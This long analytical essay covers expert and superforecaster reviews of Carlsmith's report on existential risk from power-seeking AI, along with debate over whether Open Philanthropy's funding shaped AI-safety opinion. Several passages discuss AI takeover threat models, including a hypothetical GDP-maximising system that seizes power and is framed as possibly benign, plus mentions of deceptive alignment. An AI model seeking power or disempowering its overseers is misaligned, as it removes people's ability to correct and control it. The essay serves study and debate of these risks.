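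Aschenbrenner also thought society tends to be too cautious with new technology. He noted that regulators had paused the Johnson & Johnson covid vaccine because of extremely rare side effects, and that no country had run human challenge trials in 2020, although getting vaccines earlier would have given it a great advantage over other countries. Carlsmith found this helpful but pointed to gain-of-function research as a case where people had taken large risks. The vaccine examples are also imperfect comparisons, because officials were deciding whether to expose patients to a medicine, and a government may find it much harder to give up a military advantage.

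The anonymous reviewers gave further reasons to expect that people would correct AI failures. Anonymous 1 put the probability of high-impact failures at only 10%, expecting warning shots to lead people to fix problems early. This reviewer also rejected Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, because far fewer actors will be able to build APS systems than can emit greenhouse gases. Having fewer actors should make agreement easier, though a few rivals can still race each other. Anonymous 2 suggested that warnings might come from people misusing AI, and that the report neglected the links between misuse and misalignment. For example, a terrorist attack using AI could lead to controls that also restrain misaligned systems.

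Tarsney put the probability of high-impact failures at 40%. He was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding them, but slightly less optimistic about what would happen afterwards.

### When losing power might not be a catastrophe

Several reviewers questioned the last premise, partly because they weren't sure what disempowerment would look like. Garfinkel easily recognized it in worlds where AI systems kill or imprison everyone, but he asked whether it would include the future in economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which is dominated by computer emulations of human brains. Carlsmith said he would tend to count literal emulations of people as human. He admitted it would be an edge case, and possibly a realistic one, if humans gradually lost power through voluntary trades that most of them wouldn't have wanted on reflection.

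Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these scenarios humans should have handed power to the AI systems but didn't. If so, an unplanned loss of power might be closer to a just outcome than it seems. Carlsmith allowed for this in the report, but he wanted any such transfer to be deliberate.

Aschenbrenner went furthest, giving the premise 50%. He argued partly that if people can usually stop systems with terrible goals, the systems that do take over will tend to be ones that nobody was very worried about. He imagined an AI system whose goal is to maximise GDP, and which understands GDP well enough not to just falsify the statistics. The result might be a rich world with too little opera. He thought this would be more like losing an election to a party you dislike than being conquered by the Nazis, and possibly better than what human society would manage by itself.

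Carlsmith disagreed that takeovers would mostly happen because people were relaxed about them. He expected that people would badly want to stop the process but would fail. He also thought that very few values produce a good world when something powerful pursues them to the extreme. Economic output and human welfare go together today, but he expected them to diverge under enough pressure. Indifference to what people care about would be enough to cause this, even if the systems weren't evil.

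Aschenbrenner added that AI might have better values than humans. He argued that evolution, a crude process, had still produced a sophisticated morality, and he saw no reason why AI training couldn't do the same. He halved his estimate to account for this. Carlsmith thought that a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would not end up with anything like human morality.

Aschenbrenner's explanation of his estimates suggests that his 0.5% total is too low on his own assumptions. He wrote that his 20% for disempowerment mostly counted catastrophic cases and left out the subtle ones, but he then gave only 50% to the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. If the 20% already excluded the harmless cases, much of the 50% reduction counts them twice. With Carlsmith's 95% for that premise, Aschenbrenner's total would be about 1%. With Carlsmith's timelines as well, it would be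 about 2.6%, roughly half of Carlsmith's estimate.

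## The second round with 21 superforecasters

Open Philanthropy chose the first twelve reviewers itself. For a second round, the forecasting company Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters, who filled in nearly the same survey about Carlsmith's report. Their final estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

The project began under the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Good Judgment collected the 21 forecasters' individual answers in September 2022. After FTX collapsed that November, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and paid for the work through a $231,000 contract.

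### Who chose the forecasters

People become superforecasters in two ways, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Some finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, and the company that runs it added them to its pool.

Neither route depends on what a person thinks about AI, or on knowing anyone at Open Philanthropy. This removes one filter that applied in the first round, when staff chose the reviewers. A commenter on the results called the exercise a mostly outside check on the big organisations in effective altruism, a movement tied to much of the foundation's AI work, though some of the forecasters might have belonged to that movement too.

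Choosing reviewers this way has drawbacks. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve fairly soon, often about geopolitics, and nobody can yet score a forecast about 2070. Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, but the public spreadsheet identifies them only by these labels and a number. Readers therefore can't check their expertise or their ties to the foundation, though they can for ten of the first twelve reviewers. Four of the AI experts declined to publish their reviews.

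### What they answered, alone and together

Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* describes superforecasting as a team-based process. In this exercise, the 21 forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other and change their answers, and where other superforecasters added forecasts. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest answers. The May figures therefore include forecasts from people outside the original 21, and they came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

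| Premise | Carlsmith | Median of the 21, alone | Lowest to highest, alone | Final median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 5% to 91.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 20% to 100% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 5% to 100% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 0.001% to 100% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 0% to 70% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 0.1% to 100% | 40% |
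| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 0% to 15% | 1% |

The medians of the individual answers leave out a few that were not single numbers, such as one forecaster's overall figure of "20% or around 0%". Carlsmith disclosed some changes he made to the spreadsheet after discussing them with Good Judgment. He averaged the answers of a forecaster who had used two definitions of strategic awareness, and he replaced several 0.01% entries from another because he thought that forecaster's written review warranted different answers.

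By May 2023, the superforecasters thought each of the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. Their medians for these premises multiply to about 42%, twice his 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The disempowerment premise accounts for a factor of eight in that fiftyfold gap, and the other two for about 2.5 each. So they were more worried than Carlsmith that people would have strong reasons to build systems that are hard to align, but far more confident that this would not end in a permanent loss of human power.

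Working alone, three of the 21 gave overall estimates above Carlsmith's 5%, two matched it, and fifteen gave lower ones. Their median was about a ninth of the first reviewers' 2.75%, and nobody came near the 30% or more that three of those reviewers gave. The difference may be because the foundation's choice of reviewers leaned towards people who were already worried, or because the superforecasters knew less about the subject and underrated the danger.

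Their answers on the last premise look unreliable. The median was 20% among the AI experts and about 97% among the non-experts. Knowledge of AI seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, so some of the experts may have read the question differently. One gave 0.1% for both disempowerment and catastrophe, and Anonymous 2 had also given tiny answers to both in the first round. But this can explain only part of the gap with Carlsmith, because raising the final median on this premise from 40% to 95% would take an overall estimate of 1% to about 2.4%.

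The forecasters seem to have borrowed Carlsmith's numbers less often than the first reviewers did. Eight of their 123 numerical answers on the premises (about 7%) match his exactly, compared with 14% in the first round. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since 40% and 95% are common answers.

### Multiplying or estimating directly

The added question was about the multiple-stage fallacy. It explained the worry that a chain of premises biases the result downwards, then asked forecasters whether the product of their answers differed much from their direct estimate of the overall risk, and in which direction.

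The spreadsheet has no column for the replies, but each forecaster's overall figure can be compared with the product of their six answers. The two matched, apart from rounding, for 13 of the 21 forecasters. Three gave a higher overall figure, one gave a lower one, and the other four didn't give numbers that allow a fair comparison.

Three forecasters put the overall risk higher than the product of their answers, and two of them, both AI experts, put it much higher. One gave answers that multiply to 0.007% but put the overall risk at 5%, about 700 times higher. The other's answers multiply to 0.4%, but the overall figure was 15%, the highest of the 21. If everyone had multiplied their answers to get the overall risk, two forecasters would have reached 5% instead of five.

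The final medians show a similar gap. Carlsmith (2023) noted in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that they multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the group's overall estimate of 1%. In September 2022, though, the medians multiplied to 0.9%, more than the overall median of 0.3%. Perhaps more people were estimating the total directly by May. But multiplying medians is as misleading here as it was for the first twelve reviewers, so this is only weak evidence of the fallacy.

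### AGI and loss of control

Good Judgment also asked the forecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The final medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They gave a 6% chance, assuming AGI exists by 2070, that losing control of it will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200.

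The Future Fund had published its answers to most of these questions in September 2022. It gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2043, a 60% chance by 2100, and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters agreed with it about AGI by 2100 but gave lower probabilities to AGI by 2043 and to catastrophe.

Carlsmith noted that a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 is technically compatible with an 80% chance of APS systems by then, because an APS system needs to outperform the best humans only at some powerful tasks. But he wasn't sure that the difference in thresholds justified so large a gap.

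Multiplying the 40% by the 6% gives a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by 2200 from AGI that arrives by 2070, which is twelve times the product of the six medians. The later deadline and the different definition must explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that the superforecasters found the danger more plausible when asked about it in one step.

### Carlsmith's reflections

Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' estimates. The written reviews hadn't changed his mind much. He was unsure how much to defer to numbers that didn't come with arguments he found persuasive, especially on long-term questions, where the forecasters' record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

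He was especially unwilling to defer on the last premise because he considered it mostly a question of philosophy and ethics, where skill at forecasting events is not much help.

But he also gave reasons to take the result seriously. Economists did not expect the explosive growth from AI that he thought possible, and market prices did not reflect it. The superforecasters' scepticism was further evidence that his own view might be wrong. He noted that much of the disagreement could be about how much weight to give considerations that both sides know about. Good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in that weighing, and their written arguments might not show it. If so, unpersuasive reviews are a weaker reason to ignore the superforecasters' estimates than they seem.

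Carlsmith also argued that if he would have raised his estimate had the superforecasters come out higher, consistency required him to lower it at least a little when they came out lower. Suppose someone starts at 5%, thinks there is a 70% chance that the forecasters will come out lower, and would then move to 4.5%. For their expected estimate to stay at 5%, they must be ready to move to about 6.2% in the other 30% of cases. If they were 90% sure of a lower result, they would have to be ready to move to 9.5% in the other 10%. The more someone expected the result, the less it should move them. Carlsmith hadn't written down a forecast beforehand, but he thought he would have expected lower numbers.

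He compared himself to experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. There, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast and debated dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Even after the debates, the specialists' estimates of extinction risk were much higher than the superforecasters'.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who had put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33%, asked in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten whether people like him should lower their estimates. He found the gap between the two groups strange. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up the institute ran in the spring of 2023 to look for the cause. It brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI, but neither group moved far towards the other.

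Carlsmith cited the tournament as evidence that superforecasters give lower estimates even after engaging with the arguments, but one participant objected that there had been hardly any debate in their group. Good Judgment's 21 forecasters at least had to answer questions about a single detailed report, so their exercise may be better evidence on this point than the larger tournament.

### Whether they sensed the welcome answer

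In an online discussion in 2025, Yudkowsky suggested that the superforecasters' estimates might have been low because of Open Philanthropy's influence. The foundation had run a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, and he complained that all the prize money went to essays arguing for later AI or lower risk. He thought the foundation might also have conveyed to the superforecasters, or to the institutions behind them, that it wanted disagreement in this direction. Forecasters influenced in this way would look independent because their estimates differed from the funder's, but they would be giving it only criticism it was comfortable with.

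Another participant replied that superforecasters thought fast AI progress and catastrophe were much less likely than the foundation's staff did. If the superforecasters had leaned towards their client's views, or if the client had picked people who agreed with it, their forecasts would have been closer to the staff's. The participant thought the simpler explanation was that most of the world, including superforecasters, had underestimated AI.

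This is a good answer to the claim that the funder pulled the forecasters towards its own opinion. But Yudkowsky had suggested that it pushed them away, towards lower estimates of the risk, and their estimates did end up lower than the funder's. The history of the project is more direct evidence against his suggestion. The individual forecasts date from September 2022, when the sponsor was the Future Fund, which was offering prizes for arguments that would move its 15% estimate below 7% or above 35%. After Open Philanthropy took over, the overall median rose from 0.3% to 1%. Open Philanthropy didn't announce the winners of its essay contest until months after the last forecasts.

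The answers on individual premises don't fit his suggestion well either. Forecasters trying to offer reassuring disagreement had little reason to rate alignment difficulty, or APS systems by 2070, as more likely than Carlsmith did.

A subtler influence is harder to rule out. Even without a hint from anyone, Good Judgment's forecasters could easily have treated the report's 5% estimate, which came with many warnings, as a ceiling. A participant in the 2022 tournament thought that many people there had seen Carlsmith's estimate and a similar one by Toby Ord as the alarmist position and had not wanted to go above it.

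### Their record on AI

The evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI comes mainly from the 2022 tournament. According to the reply to Yudkowsky, they expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024, $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, during the tournament, and its chief executive later said it had cost more than $100 million. Narrower estimates, which count only energy and wear on the chips, are closer to $40 million. By either measure, GPT-4 had already exceeded the 2024 forecast while some of the forecasters were still working on it.

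Estimates of the cost of the largest training runs of 2025 are in the hundreds of millions of dollars, around the level the superforecasters expected for 2050. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra had projected $1 billion for 2025, which was probably too high but much closer than the superforecasters' forecast.

Yudkowsky also recalled that superforecasters had given an AI system only a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another participant checked the tournament's report and found that the fifth percentile of their forecast was 2025, which implies a chance of at least 5%. Yudkowsky's figure was therefore too low, but the superforecasters had still thought gold by 2025 very unlikely. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

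These mistakes were part of a pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored far higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Participants in general underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it most. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the superforecasters were much weaker on AI than in general. In a survey from April and May 2026, described in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, both superforecasters and experts expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

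Critics conclude that nobody should defer to superforecasters about AI. One critic, who had spoken to many superforecasters at a previous forecasting job, often found that they were barely aware of the arguments for danger and had little interest in them. A defender answered that the chance of catastrophe also depends on regulation and on how quickly people adopt new technology, and that no specialist has a proven record on all of these. On this view, combining many fairly independent guesses may still be better than relying on one confident expert.

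The poor record is most relevant to the speed of progress, where the superforecasters were no lower than Carlsmith. They already gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would have raised their overall estimate only from 1% to 1.25%. Underestimating AI would matter more if it also led them to imagine weaker systems than Carlsmith did, because weaker systems are easier to stop. That could explain some of the gap between their 5% on disempowerment and his 40%, but none of the resolved questions tested how well people recover once a powerful system starts working against them.

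## The case that publishing the reviews weakens the charge

By October 2023, Carlsmith had published answers from 33 outside reviewers. Of these, 22 put the risk below his 5% and eight put it above. If Open Philanthropy's money had forced AI safety researchers into agreement, Carlsmith, one of its analysts, would have had little reason to publish these disagreements. But the charge of imposed consensus can mean at least four things, and each could be true without the others.

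- Enforcement: researchers must endorse the foundation's conclusions about AI risk or lose their funding.
- One-sided funding: anyone may disagree, but the grants go to work that makes sense on one view.
- Agenda-setting: the foundation chooses the question and defines the terms, so even its critics argue within its framework.
- Selected critics: the foundation decides whose disagreement gets an audience.

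In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of one-sided funding. A funder can do this and still let its grantees criticise its views. He recalled staff telling him that Carlsmith's report and Cotra's forecasts represented the foundation's view, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted money. He said that dissenting talks and party invitations would not change his mind. He wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines and higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funding or publicity.

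Publishing the reviews is strong evidence against the claim of enforcement, but much weaker evidence against the other three claims, because any of those could be true of a foundation that publishes its critics' reviews.

### Why the foundation wanted outsiders to check its reasoning

Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* gives the foundation's original case for openness, which was that philanthropists often decide behind closed doors, making it hard for outsiders to learn from or criticise them. Karnofsky had felt this strongly as an outsider himself. In 2007, he blogged that large foundations that kept their reasoning confidential were guilty of "mind-blowing arrogance".

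Nine years later he was much less enthusiastic. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only a broad outline of the foundation's thinking. Working on AI also risked making the foundation look alarmist to some people and technology-obsessed to others. General readers couldn't see the full case, so they seldom offered useful criticism, and the foundation relied on people who knew the subject well for that. It stopped writing in detail about every grant.

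Karnofsky later added that in nearly a decade of public writing, he could think of hardly any comments from unexpected sources that had changed the foundation's views. The valuable criticism came from a fairly small number of well-informed people, who usually had some relationship with the foundation. He conceded that a cynical explanation was partly right, since he had valued public discussion more when he was an outsider who needed the information.

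The worldview investigations partly returned to the older ideal of openness. Carlsmith recalled in 2025 that they were modeled on GiveWell's public write-ups explaining the cost-effectiveness of anti-malarial bednets. Karnofsky had decided in 2016 that GiveWell's standard didn't suit the foundation as a whole, and he had said that his posts on AI fell short of it. The team was therefore attempting, for its beliefs about AI, something he had called prohibitively difficult.

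Carlsmith wrote that people who cared a lot about AI could read the reports in depth, and others could at least "spot-check" them. Spot-checks can also protect people who read none of the reviews. Suppose Carlsmith had misrepresented two of the twelve reviews in his public summary, and five readers each compared one randomly chosen review with its summary. The chance that at least one would find a misrepresentation is 1 − (10/12)⁵, or about 60%. The reviewers could also check how he had summarised them. One early reader read the spreadsheet closely enough to report that it misspelled Tarsney's name.

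Carlsmith gave this account as he was leaving the foundation, and people tend to remember their old projects kindly. But it fits what Karnofsky wrote while the project was under way, so Carlsmith did not invent the aim afterwards to make the reviews look good.

### What the foundation gained and risked by publishing

The foundation didn't need to publish the reviews to benefit from them, since Carlsmith had nearly all the useful criticism before anyone else could read it. Publication mainly helped other people judge the report, though it may also have helped the foundation's reputation. Karnofsky thought public writing had been a major net benefit to that reputation, particularly for reaching people who shared the foundation's values and approach.

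Still, the foundation took a real risk. The review form already included questions about permission to publish, so the foundation was preparing for publication before it knew the answers. Its staff could have guessed that Soares would be very pessimistic, but they could hardly have known that Thorstad, who worked at an institute the foundation funded, would put the existential risk at 0.00002%, which makes the whole subject look like a waste of money.

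Holding back a hostile review would also have been risky for the foundation. Reviewers could publish their own work, as Lifland did with excerpts from his, and a critic could have damaged the foundation by revealing that it had withheld a review. A foundation that disliked criticism might therefore have published the reviews only because it had already asked for them. This makes their publication somewhat weaker evidence against the charge, but such a foundation could have avoided the risk by not asking Soares or Thorstad for reviews.

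The published reviews include reasons as well as numbers, and some of those reasons are awkward for a funder of AI safety research. Garfinkel thought that if large tasks involved many separate AI systems, serious misalignment might come from how people combined them. He said he hadn't thought about it much, but a "decent chunk" of current alignment research did not strike him as obviously relevant to that case. Carlsmith called the point about combining systems "important and useful", especially for discussions of alignment that centre on training a single system. So the foundation published a doubt about the usefulness of research it was funding, along with its own analyst's agreement with part of the reasoning.

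Garfinkel also said that the report treated arguments and counterarguments fairly and did not argue for one conclusion as a lawyer would. He had commented on earlier drafts, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but his praise should carry some weight with a reader worried about propaganda because the report had not persuaded him.

Carlsmith wrote in the report that his main hope was "not to push for a specific number" but to lay out the arguments so that people could debate them productively. He also presented the views as his own, so a researcher who rejected the 5% was formally disagreeing with only one analyst. This argument is the weakest part of the case, because a disclaimer is easy to write, and a researcher applying for a grant may care more about what the funder's staff seem to believe than about whose name is on the report.

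### Disagreement among the staff

If the foundation's staff disagreed about the risk, it is harder to say which conclusion they could have been enforcing. The best evidence that they disagreed comes from the foundation's essay contest. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote that the foundation wanted to "continually test our arguments about AI". Open Philanthropy (2023) then offered $225,000 for six essays that would inform the thinking of a panel of employees. It published the range of the panel's estimates, which was about 10% to about 45% for the chance of AGI by 2043, and about 5% to about 50% for the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

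Schukraft, who helped run the contest, described "a healthy diversity of opinions" at the foundation and said that other employees might have chosen different winners. In a later post, a member of the AI governance team wrote that "no single institutional view exists". His own inside view since 2010 had been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he was more agnostic once he allowed for other people's opinions. He also said the AI staff disagreed a lot about which grants to recommend. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* said that most people working on the foundation's AI grants had put the risk of a takeover higher than Carlsmith did.

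We can compare the panel's range with the risk that the reviewers' answers imply if APS systems become feasible by 2070. Five of the twelve reviewers (Thorstad, Anonymous 2, Garfinkel, Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1) are below 5%, and two (Kokotajlo and Soares) are above 50%. The comparison is loose because APS systems are not the same as AGI, and the contest's question set no deadline for the catastrophe. Even so, more than half of the reviewers seem to have held views outside the panel's range.

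This is good evidence against enforcement, since the foundation published opinions from well outside the range of its own judges. But it also shows that disagreement inside the foundation was limited. Although the judges' estimates spanned a tenfold range, none of the judges agreed with Garfinkel. Open Philanthropy also said that its published work on AI, including Carlsmith's, "broadly represents the views of the panel", which fits Yudkowsky's recollection better than it fits the disclaimers. The panel judged essays, not grant applications, so neither point settles how the staff awarded grants.

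### A likelihood comparison

Evidence counts against a claim if it would be less probable were the claim true than were it false. To see how much it counts, take the odds you gave the claim beforehand and multiply them by the ratio of the two probabilities:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(publication if the claim is true) / P(publication if it is false)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a foundation that enforced its conclusions would have a 5% chance of publishing reviews like these, and one that didn't would have a 30% chance. Someone who was 30% sure that the foundation enforced its conclusions had odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 5/30 gives 3 to 42, so they should be about 7% sure after the reviews were published.

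The 5% is low because enforcement works only if researchers fear that contradicting the foundation will hurt them. By publishing the reviews, the foundation itself showed every grant applicant that the head of MIRI and a philosopher at a funded institute had contradicted its analyst in opposite directions. A foundation that relied on that fear would have had good reason not to publish them.

Only the ratio of the two chances matters, so the answer would be the same if they were 0.5% and 3%. The 30% may look too high, since even tolerant foundations rarely publish hostile reviews of their own research, but lowering both chances by the same factor changes nothing. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he knew of no funder as open as his own. If he was right, publishing the reviews was unusual, but it could still be strong evidence.

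A sceptic might reply that a clever foundation would enforce its views quietly and publish some dissent for show. Raising the 5% to 15% for this reason would leave the sceptic about 18% sure instead of 7%. But if researchers can contradict the foundation in public without losing anything, and money merely tends to go to people who agree with it, the sceptic is describing one-sided funding rather than enforcement, and the reviews are much weaker evidence against that.

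The table repeats the calculation for all four claims, starting each at 30%. Several could be true at once, so the starting figures don't need to add up to 100%.

| Claim | Chance of publication if true (invented) | Chance if false (invented) | Confidence in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 5% | 30% | 7% |
| One-sided funding | 25% | 30% | 26% |
| Agenda-setting | 30% | 30% | 30% |
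| Selected critics | 20% | 30% | 22% |

Publishing the reviews hardly weakens the charge of one-sided funding, because it doesn't redirect any money. The reviews concern a belief, and the foundation had already stopped explaining every grant in detail, so an outsider can find out exactly why Carlsmith put alignment difficulty at 40% but not how much that number affected any particular grant. The table shows a small drop because the foundation might be embarrassed to publish strong objections to a view and then fund only people who hold it.

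Publication makes no difference to agenda-setting in the table, because a foundation that wanted everyone to use its terms would be glad to publish eleven reviews built around its own six premises. The content of the reviews is more informative, since the reviewers were free to attack the terms and some did. Garfinkel suggested replacing the three-part definition of an APS system with one that covers any system that can accurately predict which actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith liked part of the wording but objected that it would include systems that can generate plans without using them to pursue any goal. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2022), Lifland complained that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the risk might bias the author, the reviewers and the readers towards low estimates.

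These objections changed the questions only slightly. The superforecasters' form gained a question about the multiple-stage fallacy, which Soares and Kokotajlo had both raised, but it kept the six premises. The essay contest also had fixed questions. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays on when AGI would arrive or how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. Someone who thought both were the wrong questions would have had difficulty entering. But the funder needed answers to both to decide how much to spend on AI.

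The reviews count a little more against the charge that the foundation selected its critics. A foundation looking for agreeable critics would be unlikely to choose Soares and Thorstad, who disagree with each other even more than they disagree with Carlsmith. But the foundation chose all twelve reviewers, and Karnofsky's account of where useful criticism comes from suggests that its staff would think first of informed people they already knew. The superforecasters are better evidence against the charge because Good Judgment recruited them. If a foundation that wanted to pick its critics were half as likely to pay for a superforecaster round as one that did not, the 22% in the table would fall to about 13%.

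## The case that the charge still stands

Critics can accept that Open Philanthropy published sincere disagreement and still think it shaped what AI safety researchers believe. A funder can do that without punishing anyone, by giving most of its money to people who already lean toward its views. Researchers may also hold back criticism out of a fear that nobody at the foundation intended to create.

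### Who controlled the money

Yudkowsky put the case most bluntly in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which he posted on 20 December 2025. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had overestimated how long AI would take and underestimated its danger, and that people with these views had controlled the funding. To test this, he asked whether people who expected AI within 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding or publicity before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

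He set the cut-off at ChatGPT's release because he thought it had changed which opinions lost people respect. He theorized that the foundation had settled on beliefs that the people whose opinion it cared about would approve of. If so, its staff would have become more worried after ChatGPT whether or not their reasoning had improved.

Yudkowsky compared the situation to a sinking steamship. One passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats when someone in a much more expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within a week. The first passenger can keep shouting, but the others now have a respectable reason to stay where they are. On this view, the reviews change very little, because Soares could publish an estimate of 77% while the foundation went on spending as if 5% were right. Yudkowsky also recalled staff telling him that the views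 of Carlsmith and Cotra would govern MIRI's chances of a grant.

Several replies described what people had believed. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote that in 2017 close advisers to the foundation had expected AI within 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra did in her report. Ord wrote that in 2017 he had asked eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to each draw a curve of when they expected human-level AI. The medians of their curves were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Only two of the eight were more than 30 years away.

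This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's description of Oxford, but it doesn't meet his test. The eight worked at an institute that received the foundation's money, and nothing suggests that they decided who else got it.

Another participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with the foundation. The speakers took short timelines seriously but didn't want this known, because they feared it would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. If the memory is accurate, people close to the foundation held the dissenting view Yudkowsky was asking about, and the public heard only the more conservative one. Publishing reviews can't correct for that, because reviewers write only what they are willing to make public.

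Other replies were about the staff working on AI grants, who by one account were mostly more worried than Carlsmith. In late 2022, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident either way about an AI takeover, meaning anyone who put the odds under 10% or over 90%. Carlsmith's original 5% falls in that range, but Karnofsky's statement probably came too late to count under Yudkowsky's rules.

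The reply most relevant to funding came from a commenter who described the staff's thinking. The commenter believed that most of the foundation's AI safety funding had gone to work on scenarios more dangerous and nearer than Yudkowsky's thresholds. Many staff thought grants could do the most good in those scenarios.

But a funder with a low estimate would do the same. Suppose a foundation thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will be very dangerous and a 95% chance that everything will be fine. Safety grants are useless if everything will be fine, so all its safety money should go to work that helps if AI is very dangerous. A foundation with the two numbers reversed would also aim its grants at the dangerous scenarios. The grants' targets are therefore weak evidence of whose estimate guided the funding.

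The two foundations would differ in how much they spent and what sort of work they wanted. Yudkowsky made the second point himself. He said that if staff tell grantees the danger is probably distant and survivable, but ask for some papers about it just in case, the staff will get papers that do more harm than good. One participant called this a poor model of how the staff had thought.

Davidson's later work for the foundation comes closest to passing the test. He built a model of how quickly AI progress might accelerate, which supported fairly short timelines. The foundation published it about two months after ChatGPT came out, but someone who worked on the engineering said the basic model existed by December 2021 and Davidson spent the next year adding features and responding to feedback. So the foundation was paying for this work well before the cut-off, though it didn't promote it until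 afterwards.

The replies make it hard to argue that more pessimistic views had no influence, but how much they had is unclear. The commenters and Yudkowsky were all relying on memory, and outsiders can't check either side against the grants because the foundation stopped explaining every grant in 2016. The grants to MIRI described earlier don't settle the question, since they came before Carlsmith wrote his report.

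Some people objected to the word "bad" instead. A commenter called titotal pointed out that neither human-level AI nor the catastrophe has happened, so nobody knows whose probabilities were wrong. Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, noted that Cotra had been predicting AI that would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year, a very demanding standard, and his own median for that was still about 2045. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had seen the foundation's reports as honest attempts to make its reasoning public. He agreed that it was somewhat awkward for a large funder to write them, but thought this mattered less than having the conversation.

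Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest, but complained that they hadn't treated it as a hard problem to form beliefs uninfluenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". His reply has force because the charge of imposed consensus doesn't require the foundation to have been dishonest, or even mistaken. If its money spread a true belief among researchers who would otherwise have rejected it, their agreement would still be poor evidence for that belief.

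### Which arguments won the prizes

Yudkowsky's most checkable claim is about the foundation's essay contest. He thought anyone who understood the organisation could have predicted the contest's one-sided results. Schukraft (2023) named the six winners, chosen from 135 entries, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* on 29 September 2023.

One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow. They argued that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, interest rates would be much higher, since people who expect to become far richer, or to die, have less reason to save. So either the markets are badly wrong or such AI isn't close. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed the idea that human evolution is evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities after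 which it no longer behaves well. Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, is the best-known proponent of that idea, so the foundation paid for a rebuttal of one of the reviewers.

The second prizes of $37,500 went to David Wheaton for *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and to Zach Freitas-Groff for an estimate of the danger based on the record of comparable events. The third prizes of $25,000 went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and to Bates for the essay that put the risk at about 1.6%.

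Yudkowsky was essentially right about the essays' direction. None of the six titles suggests an argument for earlier AI or greater danger, and Schukraft agreed that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. Yudkowsky's description needs two small corrections. Only one essay was mainly about timelines, and Cohen's conclusion applies to only one way of building AI, so someone terrified of the other ways could accept it.

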